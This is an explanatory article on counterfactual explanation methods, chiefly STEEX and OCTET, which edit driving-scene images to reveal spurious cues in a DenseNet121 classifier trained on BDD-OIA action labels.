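# Spurious contextual cues in counterfactual explanations for driving-scene classifiers

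## What does a driving-scene classifier decide, and what makes a cue spurious?

A driving-scene classifier is an image-recognition model that takes a picture from a car's camera and outputs which actions are open to the car, such as moving forward or turning right. Like other deep neural networks, it learns from labelled examples, and its outputs come without reasons. It can therefore classify its test images correctly by relying on parts of the picture that have nothing to do with driving. A counterfactual explanation can reveal this. It is a realistic, slightly edited version of the picture on which the classifier gives a different answer, and the differences between the two pictures show what the answer depended on. Sometimes the difference is a coloured gleam on a building, which means there is a fault in either the classifier or the editing.

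### The classifier and its training data

Much of the published work examines one network, a DenseNet121, which is a widely used 121-layer design for image recognition. *STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022), a counterfactual method, examines only the network's answer to whether the car can move forward. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies four yes/no outputs of the same network: Move Forward, Stop, Turn Left and Turn Right. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) reuses the trained weights from *STEEX*, and *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) also takes its classifiers from earlier papers. Sharing a model makes the methods easy to compare, but findings from several papers may describe one trained network rather than driving classifiers in general.

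The training images come originally from *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 100,000 driving videos, each 40 seconds long. Tens of thousands of drivers uploaded them from New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other populous parts of the United States. The footage is split about equally between day and night and includes rain and snow.

Most driving is uneventful, and images of empty roads reveal little about how a model decides. For *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) therefore selected crowded scenes from BDD100K, with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles, and had crowd workers label them. Their dataset, BDD-OIA (for "object induced actions"), contains 22,924 five-second clips. They used only the final frame of each clip, which gave 16,082 images for training, 2,270 for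 validation and 4,572 for testing. More recently, *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026) used 22,835 of these frames.

Each BDD-OIA label records whether an action is possible, not what the driver did. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) gives the example [1,1,0,0], where the four labels show that the car can move forward or slow down but can't turn left or right. Xu and colleagues chose this format because a driver who carries straight on may also have been free to turn, and labels derived from the car's motion sensors don't show that. Among 11,236 training images with sensor-derived labels, they found only 111 left turns and 94 right turns, so a network could score well by never predicting a turn. They also merged turns with lane changes, so a "yes" for Turn Right may mean only that the lane to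 the right is free.

By this definition, Stop and Move Forward can both be true, since a car on a clear road may do either. In practice, the annotators seem to have treated them as near opposites. Xu and colleagues count 12,491 Move Forward labels and 10,432 Stop labels. The total is 22,923, one fewer than the number of clips, as we would expect if almost every scene received exactly one of the two. Near-opposite labels would also fit with how Jacob and colleagues write "Stop" above images for which the classifier's actual output is that the car cannot move forward.

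The annotations also contain mistakes. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows a scene annotated "traffic light is green" where no traffic light is visible. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) removed duplicates and images with missing annotations, which left 7,946 training images, about half the original number. A classifier that disagrees with its label is therefore not always wrong, and determining the correct action requires looking at the scene.

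### Context and spurious cues

The possible actions in a scene depend on a few objects and markings, such as a traffic light, a pedestrian on the crossing, a solid line, or the car in front. Context is everything else in the image. A spurious cue is a feature that influences the classifier but has no bearing on the correct action.

To show that a cue is spurious, we need evidence that it influences the classifier's output and that it has no bearing on the correct driving action. An experiment can test for influence by changing only that cue in the image and checking whether the output changes. Whether the cue bears on the correct action is a judgement about driving, which testing the classifier cannot supply. Three examples show how easy or hard that judgement can be.

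- **A red traffic light facing the car.** This is relevant. If the light turns green and nothing else blocks the way, the correct answer for Move Forward changes from no to yes, and the classifier's answer ought to change with it.
- **A brake light in another lane.** This is relevant only sometimes. A car braking two lanes away usually has no effect on whether one can drive on. It matters if that car is about to merge, or if the question is whether to move into its lane. When Zemni and colleagues found that the brake lights of an additional vehicle could switch the output to Stop, they called the finding unexpected and a reason to investigate further, which is about as much as one can say without settling what that vehicle was doing.
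- **The colour of a building.** This is irrelevant. Repainting a façade leaves the car with exactly the options it had before.

A cue can be spurious and still predict the label well. Suppose most training pictures with brightly lit shopfronts come from junctions where traffic had stopped. A classifier that associates lit shopfronts with Stop would be right more often than chance on similar pictures, and this would raise its score on an ordinary accuracy test. Its dependence on the shopfronts would show only in a test that changed them and kept the rest of the picture the same.

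A driving classifier needs access to the whole image, including the buildings, and not just to a few objects. Xu and colleagues compared networks by F1 score, which combines missed and false detections into a number between 0 and 1. On the four actions, a network that received only features of individual detected objects scored 0.605, one that received only features of the whole scene scored 0.704, and one that received both scored 0.734. Their "scene context" includes the layout of the road and the position of objects on it, much of which is relevant to the correct action.

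The four action labels don't show which part of the image justified them. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of adding this information to training. Their annotators had also chosen from 21 explanations, such as "traffic light is green" or "solid line on the left". A network trained to predict both actions and explanations reached the 0.734 just mentioned, against 0.675 for the same network trained on actions alone. The gain was larger for left turns, from 0.419 to 0.630. The counterfactual studies examine a DenseNet121 trained only on the action labels, so it can rely on any feature that correlates with them.

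### What a counterfactual explanation is

The term "counterfactual explanation" comes from work on law and automated decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person with an income of £30,000 who is refused a loan and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. The applicant can understand this without knowing how the algorithm works. The explanation describes only how the decision depends on its inputs, and it can expose a spurious cue because it can be true even if that dependence makes no sense in the world.

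For a driving classifier, the input is the query image and the different outcome is the target class, for example "can move forward" where the classifier had answered "cannot". Jacob and colleagues state the search for a counterfactual explanation as a minimisation:

minimise over x:  DecisionLoss(M(x), y) + λ · Distance(q, x)

Here M is the driving classifier, q the query image, y the target class and x the edited image. The search changes only x and leaves the classifier's weights fixed.

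The decision loss measures how far the classifier is from giving the target answer. Jacob and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the probability that M assigns to y. The loss is about 3.9 when that probability is 2%, about 0.7 at 50%, and about 0.02 at 98%. Reducing the loss pushes the image across the boundary between the two answers.

The distance measures how much x differs from q and keeps the explanation readable. If the search could redraw the whole street, the answer would change but nobody could tell which edit changed it. The weight λ sets the balance between changing the answer and keeping the edits small. If λ is very small, the search makes larger edits than it needs to, and if λ is very large, the best solution is to leave the image nearly as it was, so the answer never changes. Zemni and colleagues ran their method at several values of λ to chart this trade-off.

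Because M is differentiable, a computer can calculate how a small change to each number in x would alter the sum, shift all the numbers slightly in the direction that improves it, and repeat. Training a neural network uses the same procedure but adjusts the weights and keeps the images fixed.

Wachter and colleagues point out that if a counterfactual changes an attribute, the decision depended on that attribute in that case, but leaving an attribute unchanged does not show that it was irrelevant. There are usually many ways to change a decision, and each search returns one. For example, an edit that turns a traffic light green does not show that the classifier ignores the buildings behind the light.

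### Why the search needs a generator

If the search runs directly on pixels, it finds a solution that explains nothing. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it, and that the same change could also fool a second network trained on different images. Researchers call such an altered image an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the original and altered images as so similar that a person would think they were the same.

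*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed the weakness mainly to the linear behaviour of neural networks. A driving image of 512 by 256 pixels with three colour channels has 393,216 numbers. If the output responds roughly linearly, tiny shifts in these numbers, each in the direction that favours the target class, add up to a large shift in the output. No single pixel changes enough for anyone to notice. The minimisation above tends to produce such shifts because they reduce the decision loss sharply while hardly increasing the distance.

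Wachter and colleagues had already written that adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, and that a counterfactual has to come from a *possible* world as well as a close one. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this by also requiring the edited image to have at least a minimum probability under the distribution of real images of the target class.

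Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples differ in kind. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that the two are formally equivalent and differ in whether the change means anything to a person. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that they also differ formally, in how close the altered input must be to the original and in how the new answer relates to the true label, since an adversarial example is by definition an error and a counterfactual need not be.

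When an edit turns a red light green in a driving scene, the classifier's answer and the true label both change. But if tinting a façade changes the classifier's answer, the true label stays the same, so the classifier must be wrong on one of the two images. A counterfactual that reveals a spurious cue therefore resembles an explanation, because a person can see and understand the change, and also an adversarial example, because the classifier makes a mistake.

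To keep the edits visible and plausible, researchers add a generator, a model trained to produce realistic images. The generator G builds an image from a list of numbers, the latent code z, and the search now changes the code instead of the pixels:

minimise over z:  DecisionLoss(M(G(z)), y) + λ · Distance(z₀, z)

The code z₀ is the one from which the generator G comes closest to reproducing the query image, and the image G produces from it is the reconstruction. Every candidate must now be an image that G can produce, which largely rules out adversarial pixel noise. The drawback is that the explanation now also depends on a second trained model, which has its own flaws.

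Two families of generator dominate. One is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The first produces images, and the second learns to tell them from real photographs. The first network improves until its images are hard to distinguish from real ones. *STEEX* and *OCTET* use GANs.

During training, random noise is gradually added to real images, and a diffusion model learns to remove it step by step. To make a counterfactual, Guo and colleagues add noise to the query image, stopping before it is completely obscured, and then remove the noise while the classifier's gradient steers the result towards the target class.

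### How this differs from a saliency map

Before counterfactuals, the usual way to explain an image classifier's decision was a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels or regions that most influenced the output. A saliency map locates an influential region but doesn't show which of its features mattered. In an example from Jacob and colleagues, it is useful to know that a self-driving car stopped because of a traffic light, but more important to know that the light's red colour was decisive. Zemni and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian, where highlighting the person doesn't show whether it mattered that they were facing the car.

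This gap can mislead in two ways when cues are spurious. A bright patch over a façade would raise suspicion without showing whether the classifier was responding to the façade's colour, brightness or texture. A bright patch over a traffic light would look reassuring even if the classifier were responding to the shape of the housing rather than the colour of the lamp.

Zemni and colleagues cite earlier work showing that some saliency maps can be independent of the model and just trace the edges in the picture. According to *What Do They See?* (2026), pixel-level maps are hard to check in dense traffic and may not separate an object's importance from side effects of hiding it.

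Guo and colleagues go further and write that counterfactuals uncover causal factors, while saliency maps show only correlated regions. That division is too sharp, because their own method uses the classifier's gradients to decide which parts of the image to edit, and many saliency maps are computed from the same gradients. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the two kinds of explanation as complementary, which fits the practice better.

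### Three common measurements

Papers on counterfactual explanations report mostly the same scores. None of the three below depends on the correct action, so an edit that tints a building can score as well as one that changes a traffic light.

The **flip rate**, which some papers call the success rate, is the share of edited images that the classifier assigns to the target class. It is often close to 100%: Jacob and colleagues report more than 99.5% for all five classifiers they tested. Adversarial examples also count as successes, so a high flip rate is a minimum requirement but doesn't show that the edits explain anything.

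The **Fréchet Inception Distance (FID)** measures how realistic a whole set of images is. A pretrained network converts the real and the edited images into lists of features, and the FID compares the average and spread of the two sets of features. A lower score is better. Driving scenes are harder by this measure than face portraits. Jacob and colleagues obtained an FID of 10.2 when explaining a smile classifier on small face portraits and 58.8 on BDD100K, where an earlier method scored 141.6. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that the usual calculation is biased. Most pixels in a counterfactual are unchanged, so comparing the edited images with their own originals makes them look more realistic than they are. For their version, called sFID, they split the dataset in two, edit one half, compare it with the unedited half and average over ten repetitions.

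**LPIPS** (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images using the internal features of a neural network, and a lower value means that they look more alike. A low value between a query image and its counterfactual indicates a small edit. Zemni and colleagues caution that LPIPS gives disproportionate weight to structural changes, so moving one car can raise the value more than recolouring a large surface. Guo and colleagues also use LPIPS to compare several counterfactuals of the same query image with one another, where a higher value is better because it means that the explanations are more varied.

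## How can the look of one part of a scene be changed while its layout stays fixed?

The distance term keeps edits small, but even a small edit to a street scene can alter a traffic light, a brake light and the sky together. A person comparing the two images can't tell which of these changes affected the classifier's decision. *STEEX* limits the options by keeping the layout fixed, so that every car, building and stretch of road stays where it is and only its appearance may change. A user can limit the search further, for example to the buildings alone.

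### Two earlier methods

In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019) trained a GAN to alter an image so that a classifier's output shifts by a requested amount. Requesting increasingly large shifts produces a series of portraits that runs from "not smiling" to "smiling". One part of the loss penalises any gap between the requested output and the classifier's actual output on the new image. Another penalises differences between the original face and the face produced by reversing the shift. Because the classifier is used to train the generator, each new classifier needs a new generator. They tested the method on faces and chest X-rays at 128 by 128 pixels.

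In *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) trained their generator without the classifier. Their method, DiVE, uses a variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and another rebuilds the image from that list. DiVE then searches for several changes to the list at once and penalises changes that resemble one another.

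Rodríguez and colleagues wanted to avoid what they call trivial explanations. A counterfactual for a smile classifier usually adds or removes a smile, which doesn't help a developer find hidden faults. One version of DiVE therefore estimates how strongly each number in the list influences the classifier and confines each search to a different group of numbers, so that the searches can't all change the most influential ones. For a driving classifier, the trivial explanation would be a red light turning green. *STEEX* lets the user avoid this by excluding the traffic lights from the search.

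Progressive Exaggeration and DiVE were not designed for street scenes. According to Jacob and colleagues, the way Progressive Exaggeration changes style doesn't suit images with many small, independent objects, and autoencoders like DiVE's need images with a fairly regular structure, such as centred faces.

### From a photograph to labels and codes

*STEEX* uses three networks, all trained without the driving classifier. The first, DeepLabV3, is a segmentation network that produces the layout, a map labelling each pixel as one of 20 classes such as road, car, truck or tree.

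*SEAN* (Zhu, Abdal and colleagues, 2019) introduced the other two networks, an encoder and a generator, for interactive image editing. The encoder computes 512 features across the image and averages each one over all the pixels of a class, which gives the class a latent code of 512 numbers describing how it looks in that image. The averaging is meant to remove information about shape, which the label map already supplies. With 20 classes, the codes contain 10,240 numbers in total, far fewer than the number of pixel values in the image.

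The generator builds the picture from the label map and the codes over several layers. At each layer it copies the code of each class to the pixels with that label and uses it to adjust the layer's internal values:

adjusted value = γ · (h − μ) / σ + β

Here h is the value before adjustment, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the values in the same channel. The scale γ and the shift β differ from pixel to pixel. Each is a weighted average of two quantities, one computed from the codes and one from the label map alone. Changing the code for buildings therefore changes the colour and texture of the façades, while the label map fixes their outlines. Zhu and colleagues observed that the earlier layers control larger features and the later layers mainly control the colour scheme.

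Jacob and colleagues trained the encoder and generator together to reproduce photographs from their labels and codes. They used 10,000 BDD100K images with annotated label maps, and trained the segmentation network on the same images.

### The search for a different answer

With the label map written as S, the objective from the previous section becomes:

minimise over z:  −log p(y | G(S, z)) + λ · Σ_c ‖z_c − z₀,c‖²

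The first term is the same decision loss as before, where p is the classifier's probability. In the second term, z_c is the current code of class c, and z₀,c is the code that the encoder computed for that class from the query image. The second term adds up the squared differences between the two codes over all 512 entries and all classes.

The pseudo-code that Jacob and colleagues published runs as follows:

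1. Classify the query image and set the opposite answer as the target.
2. Compute the label map and the codes, which give the reconstruction. The search starts there.
3. Generate an image from the current codes, classify it, and compute the objective.
4. Follow the gradient back through the classifier and the generator to the codes, and change the codes slightly in the direction that lowers the objective.
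5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until 100 steps are complete, and return the final image.

The optimiser is Adam, a common form of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.01, and λ is 0.3. Both settings limit the size of the edits. Raising the target probability from 2% to 98% lowers the decision loss by about 3.9, so at λ = 0.3 the overall loss falls only if the squared changes in the codes add up to less than about 13. Adam also moves each number in the codes by roughly the learning rate at each step, so over 100 steps no number can move by much more than 1.

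Jacob and colleagues chose 0.3 because it was the highest weight at which more than 99.5% of the edits to training images still changed the classifier's prediction. This choice largely explains why they also report a flip rate above 99.5% for new images. When Zemni and colleagues reran *STEEX* on four driving labels at several weights, the flip rate was 99.9% or 100% at the lowest weight. At the highest, it was about 93% for Move Forward and only 44% for Turn Right.

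Removing the distance term altogether does more damage. When high-quality portraits were edited to change the output of a classifier for "young", a face-recognition network matched 96% of the edited faces to the original person with the term in place, but only 37% without it.

The squared distance also affects which edits the search tends to find. Moving one number by 2 adds 4 to the squared distance, whereas moving two numbers by 1 each adds only 2. If two classes both influence the classifier, changing each of them a little therefore usually adds less than changing one a lot. Jacob and colleagues describe their edits as sparse, and many do look that way, but nothing in this term makes the search more likely to leave a class completely unchanged.

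### Restricting the search to chosen regions

In one of Jacob and colleagues' examples, the camera faces a red traffic light with a stopped car ahead, and the classifier predicts that the camera's car cannot move forward. An unrestricted search turns the light green and switches off the stopped car's brake lights. Together, these edits change the prediction, but the result doesn't show whether both were needed.

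In a region-targeted counterfactual, the user names one or more classes, and the search may change only their codes. The other codes keep the values that the encoder gave them. In the code that Jacob and colleagues released, the user lists the classes by name in a single option, for example "road,car,motorcycle". The user can then test whether changing the buildings alone can flip the classifier's answer, for instance, rather than asking more generally what matters.

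For the scene with the red light and the stopped car, the possible searches compare as follows.

| Codes that may change | Possible edit | Can the car now move forward? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | The light turns green | No, the stopped car is still in the way |
| Car | The brake lights go out | No, the light is still red |
| Building | The façades change colour | No, nothing relevant has changed |
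| Traffic light and car | Both of the first two edits | Perhaps, if the car ahead is about to pull away |

In this scene, the classifier would be wrong to change its answer in any of the first three searches, because either obstacle is enough to keep the car where it is. Jacob and colleagues ran the first search, and the green light alone changed the answer. They treat this as a possible safety problem because the classifier would send the car towards a stationary vehicle.

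On a clear road, a classifier's decision should depend on the traffic light and, as in any scene, should not change when only the buildings do. Jacob and colleagues found scenes in which an edit aimed only at the buildings, which added green or red gleams to the façades, changed the decision. It is uncertain whether the edit stayed inside the buildings, since other regions can also differ slightly from the query image, mostly because of reconstruction errors.

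A search that fails to flip the answer is weaker evidence, because it may have needed more than 100 steps or a smaller λ, or the generator may be unable to draw the change that would have worked. Jacob and colleagues illustrate targeted searches on the driving classifier with two scenes each for traffic lights, cars, roads and buildings, but give no flip rates. Their results establish that building edits can change the answer, but not how common this or any other kind of dependence is.

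Targeted searches can also suggest which of two regions matters more to the classifier. For three portraits that a classifier had called young, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.74 and 0.95, Jacob and colleagues ran one search on the skin, neck and nose and another on the hair and eyebrows. The first lowered the probabilities to 0.12, 0.05 and 0.10, mostly by adding wrinkles. The second lowered them to 0.39, 0.19 and 0.46 and greyed the hair slightly. They suggest that the classifier may rely mostly on skin. This is plausible, but they note that the codes of different classes can be on different scales, so the same distance penalty may allow a more visible change to the skin than to the hair.

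### How realistic the edited scenes are

Progressive Exaggeration, an earlier method, had an FID of 141.6 on BDD100K, against 58.8 for *STEEX*. Jacob and colleagues retrained it on driving images using its public code, but the images it produced were blurred and lacked important details of the scene. DiVE produced nothing usable because almost all its reconstructions were nearly uniform grey.

The scores on portraits suggest that DiVE's trouble begins well before driving scenes. For the smile classifier, the three methods had these FIDs:

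| Images | Progressive Exaggeration | DiVE | *STEEX* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 128 × 128 | 35.8 | 29.4 | 10.2 |
| Faces, 256 × 256 | 52.4 | 107.0 | 21.9 |

DiVE did better than Progressive Exaggeration on the small portraits but much worse on the large ones, because its autoencoder did not preserve the person's identity well. When Jacob and colleagues used it to reconstruct the large portraits without any counterfactual search, the face-recognition network matched only 45.9% of the reconstructions to the original person.

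The same check on *STEEX* shows that most of its FID comes from the generator. Its reconstructions of the driving images already have an FID of 56.3, and the search adds only 2.5 points. The edits therefore do little damage to the picture, and more photorealistic results would mainly require a better generator.

The reconstruction can also lose details that matter for driving. Zemni and colleagues found that *STEEX* reconstructions sometimes lack lane lines and brake lights, although small background details such as the shape of trees were sometimes more accurate than in reconstructions from their own method, *OCTET*. The encoder's averaging is a likely reason. A lane line covers little of the road and a brake light covers little of a car, so neither contributes much to the average for its class. When such a detail disappears, the search starts from a scene in which the correct action may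 already be different.

### What the design cannot do

***STEEX* cannot move, add or remove objects.** A driver's options often depend on how far away the next car is or whether someone is on the crossing, and *STEEX* cannot test either factor. Jacob and colleagues accepted this limit because an unchanged layout makes the original and counterfactual images easier to compare, and they left such changes to future work. Zemni and colleagues consider the fixed layout a severe restriction on the search.

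**All objects of a class share one code.** If the classifier responds to the brake lights of the car directly ahead, the search has to change the code shared by every car in the picture. Zemni and colleagues observed that *STEEX* tends to restyle a whole class when only one object matters to the decision.

The shared code also weakens one of Jacob and colleagues' inferences. In one counterfactual, the brake lights of the car in front faded more than those of a car to the side, and they suggest that the classifier had learned to rely mostly on the car in front. But the generator drew both cars from the same code, so the difference may reflect how it draws cars of different sizes and in different positions. Zhu and colleagues describe a variant of their encoder with a separate code for each object, which would allow a cleaner test, but it requires training data in which annotators have marked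 every object individually.

Before *STEEX*'s generator and segmentation network can be trained, someone has to label the pixels of thousands of street scenes. After training, *STEEX* works on unlabelled images because the segmentation network predicts the label map. On the larger portraits, Jacob and colleagues found that these predicted maps were almost as good as human annotations, with an FID of 21.9 against 21.2 for the smile classifier. They compared the two only on faces, and a segmentation network has many more chances to misclassify pixels in a crowded street at night.

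## How can single objects be moved, added or removed to test their influence?

*OCTET* gives each object in a driving scene its own code, so a search can move, resize, restyle, add or remove one car without changing the others. Zemni and colleagues designed it to avoid two limits of *STEEX*, which keeps the layout fixed and uses a single code for all objects of a class. *OCTET* first fits the generator's codes to the query image, then changes those codes until the classifier's decision flips.

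### A street made of forty blobs

The generator is adapted from *BlobGAN* (Epstein, Park and colleagues, 2022), a GAN that composes a scene from soft-edged ellipses, or blobs. Five numbers set each blob's centre (two coordinates), scale, aspect ratio and angle. A much longer list of numbers, the style vector, describes the blob's appearance. The original bedroom model used 10 blobs, but Zemni and colleagues use 40 because a street contains more objects.

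A layout network first turns random noise into a set of blobs. A rendering step then draws the blobs on a coarse grid, and further layers turn the grid into an image. The rendering step computes how opaque a blob is at each point:

opacity = sigmoid(s − d)

Here s is the blob's scale, and d is the squared distance from its centre, adjusted for the shape and angle of the ellipse. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the centre, where d is 0, the opacity is about 0.95 for a scale of 3 and less than 0.01 for a scale of −5. Lowering the scale therefore removes an object, and raising it brings the object back. Zemni and colleagues treat any blob with a scale of zero or less as absent.

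The blobs also have a depth order. If a car's blob has an opacity of 0.9 at a point in the image, a blob behind it keeps only a tenth of its own opacity there. When the front car moves aside, the generator draws whatever the hidden blob represents.

Blobs come to match objects even though no labels specify which blob should be a car. Epstein and colleagues explain that a single set of features governs everything inside a blob, which encourages the region to look like one object. They also shift the blobs slightly at random during training so that the generator can't rely on their exact positions. After training on bedroom images, their model could remove the bed from a room, although rooms without beds are extremely rare in the training images.

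Epstein and colleagues found that their models struggled to separate small objects, such as lamps on desks, and occasionally failed to separate the appearance of the foreground from that of the background. Traffic lights and distant pedestrians are also small, so a version for driving scenes may well have the same difficulty.

Training the driving version took 17 days on one Nvidia A100 processor. Unlike *STEEX*, it needed no labelled images.

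### Fitting the blobs to a photograph

A GAN turns codes into images but has no built-in way to turn a photograph into codes. Recovering the codes is known as inversion. For this, Zemni and colleagues train an encoder, a network that predicts the blobs from an image. They begin with generated images, for which the correct codes are known, and then add real ones. The encoder's prediction gets the rough structure and colours right but misses fine detail, so an optimiser refines it separately for each query image:

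minimise over φ, ψ:  LPIPS(G(φ, ψ), q) + L2(G(φ, ψ), q) + L2(f(G(φ, ψ)), f(q)) + L2((φ, ψ), E(q))

The spatial values of all the blobs are φ, and their style vectors are ψ. As before, G is the generator and q is the query image. E(q) is the encoder's prediction for q, f stands for the features in the driving classifier's last convolutional layer, and L2 measures the difference between two lists of numbers.

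The first term makes the reconstruction similar to the query image, as measured by a network trained to assess similarity, and the second makes the individual pixels match. The third preserves whatever the classifier responds to. The fourth keeps the codes near the encoder's prediction, so that the optimiser doesn't settle on codes that reproduce the query image in an unusual way.

Zemni and colleagues left out each term in turn and measured the reconstructions:

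| Terms in the loss | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 53.3 | 0.423 |
| Without LPIPS | 50.2 | 0.562 |
| Without the pixel difference | 57.0 | 0.427 |
| Without the classifier's features | 54.4 | 0.415 |
| Without the encoder's prediction | 52.0 | 0.418 |

The paper states that the first two terms improve both scores, but its own figures show a better FID without the LPIPS term. The third term hardly affects how the images look, but it helps keep the classifier's answer the same, which happens for 91.3% of reconstructions with the term and 73.0% without it.

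Zemni and colleagues kept the fourth term, although the scores alone would justify dropping it, because some objects disappeared without it, especially grey cars that blend into the road. One missing car barely affects an average over a thousand images, but it can change which actions the driver can take in that scene.

The third term also makes the reconstruction depend on the classifier being examined, so in *OCTET* two classifiers may start from slightly different copies of the photograph. In *STEEX*, every classifier starts from the same copy because the encoder and generator do not depend on the classifier.

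### Changing the blobs until the answer flips

The second stage starts from the fitted codes, φ^q and ψ^q, and solves:

minimise over φ, ψ:  DecisionLoss(M(G(φ, ψ)), y) + λ · Σ_k ( ‖φ_k − φ_k^q‖₁ + ‖ψ_k − ψ_k^q‖₁ )

The sum runs over all the blobs, and the double bars with a small 1 denote the L1 distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes without squaring them. Unlike the squared distance in *STEEX*, the L1 distance doesn't favor spreading an edit over many numbers, because moving two numbers by 1 each gives the same total as moving one number by 2.

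The two distances also treat very small changes differently. A change of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the squared distance, but it adds the full 0.01 to the L1 distance. Suppose λ is 0.1, so that under L1 each unit of change adds a penalty of 0.1. The search will then change a number that lowers the decision loss by 0.3 per unit, but not one that lowers it by only 0.05. If a parked car has little influence on the classifier, all the numbers in its blob fall below the 0.1 threshold, and the search leaves the car unchanged.

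Zemni and colleagues chose the L1 distance to limit both the number of blobs that change and the kinds of edit made to each. It limits the number of blobs only indirectly, because it adds up changes to the numbers describing the blobs instead of counting the blobs changed. Changing one number in each of ten blobs gives the same distance as changing ten numbers in one blob by the same amounts. Edits therefore concentrate on a few objects only if the classifier depends mainly on a few objects.

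The formula also gives positions and styles equal weight. In BlobGAN, the centre coordinates run from 0 to 1. If *OCTET* keeps that scale, sliding a car across the whole image adds only 1 to the distance, while a style change can alter hundreds of numbers. This may be why Zemni and colleagues found that objects moved a lot at some values of λ.

Some counterfactuals still differ from the query image in many places. Zemni and colleagues attribute this mainly to the inversion, which alters the image before the search begins. To check, they ran the search on images made by the generator, which need no inversion, and judged the edits sparse. They decided against adding a penalty on changed pixels because it would heavily penalize any edit that moves an object.

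### Choosing which object to test

A user restricts the search by choosing which values may change. Fixing all the spatial values limits the search to style, and fixing all the style vectors limits it to positions and sizes. To test one object, the user lets only the values for its blob change.

In one scene, the classifier predicted that the car could go left. An unrestricted search changed this to "cannot" by moving the parked cars on the left closer. When Zemni and colleagues allowed only a yellow car to change, the search moved it to the left, and when they allowed only the road to change, it added a double line. All these edits plausibly affect whether a driver may go left, so a sound classifier might respond to any of them.

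In another scene, the car in front seemed to have its brake lights on, yet the classifier did not predict Stop. A search that changed only that car flipped the prediction to Stop by moving the car closer and making its brake light stand out more. Since both features changed together, the result doesn't show whether either change alone would have been enough. Running one search on the car's position and another on its style would separate their effects.

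The user can also free blobs that are switched off, which lets the search add an object. Such a search produced the unexpected finding about the brake lights of an additional vehicle.

All this requires knowing which of the 40 blobs corresponds to which object. Zemni and colleagues worked this out as follows:

1. They switched off each blob in 200 generated scenes and used a segmentation network to count how many pixels of each class disappeared. Blobs 14, 18, 23, 29, 30 and 35 turned out very likely to be cars.
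2. They plotted the centres of each blob over 10,000 generated images. Blob 30 usually lies in the middle of the picture and blob 35 on the right.
3. They resized and moved these blobs by hand and checked that the expected car changed.

The blobs' roles stayed the same across images, so they don't have to be identified again for every query. But the BDD-OIA scenes were selected for having more than five vehicles, and many have more cars than the six car blobs listed. Some cars probably share a blob or belong to one that mainly represents something else, so a test meant to change one car may also change a neighbouring object.

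### Comparison with STEEX

Zemni and colleagues compared *OCTET* with *STEEX* on the four outputs of the same DenseNet121. They ran each method at several values of λ and plotted FID against LPIPS, where lower is better for both. The fairest comparison is between *STEEX* and the style-only version of *OCTET*, because neither can move objects.

*OCTET* had a lower FID than *STEEX*, both with and without spatial edits. The style-only version also had a lower LPIPS, which Zemni and colleagues attribute to its ability to restyle a single object, whereas *STEEX* restyles a whole class. Full *OCTET* covered a wide range of LPIPS values, as expected, because LPIPS is highly sensitive to moved objects.

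Much of this advantage existed before the search began. On 1,000 validation images, *OCTET*'s reconstructions had an FID of 53.3 and an LPIPS of 0.423, compared with 60.2 and 0.435 for *STEEX*, even though *STEEX* had the correct label maps as extra input. Jacob and colleagues had reported an FID of 56.3 for *STEEX* reconstructions, so scores from separate papers are not interchangeable.

The flip rates, in per cent, ranged as follows across the values of λ:

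| Output | *OCTET* | *OCTET*, style only | *STEEX* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move Forward | 93.6–100 | 90.3–100 | 92.9–100 |
| Stop | 87.0–99.2 | 85.9–98.9 | 91.8–99.9 |
| Turn Left | 80.1–99.7 | 81.2–99.0 | 85.1–100 |
| Turn Right | 85.3–99.9 | 80.1–99.5 | 44.1–100 |

The lower ends depend on how large a λ Zemni and colleagues tried, so they aren't a fair basis for ranking the methods. At the upper ends, *STEEX* flips at least as many answers as *OCTET* for every output. In the style-only column, changes of appearance alone can flip about 99% of the answers or more, so the ability to move objects hardly affects whether a counterfactual exists, but it does let the user find out whether position matters.

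The pictures from both methods are much less realistic than photographs. Guo and colleagues have since reported an FID of 3.19 on BDD100K with a diffusion model, although the usual FID calculation gives overly good scores to methods that leave most pixels unchanged.

*OCTET* takes about 28 seconds per counterfactual when it processes images in batches of 16. Inversion takes roughly 24 of those seconds (85%), and the search takes the other 4. A user who saves the fitted blobs could run ten different searches on one scene without repeating the inversion, which would take little more than a minute instead of nearly five.

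### From yes/no answers to driveable area

Only the decision loss depends on the type of output produced by the model being explained. With a different loss, the same search can explain other differentiable models. Zemni and colleagues tried this with a DeepLabV3 network trained to segment BDD100K images into the car's own lane, the driveable lanes beside it, and background.

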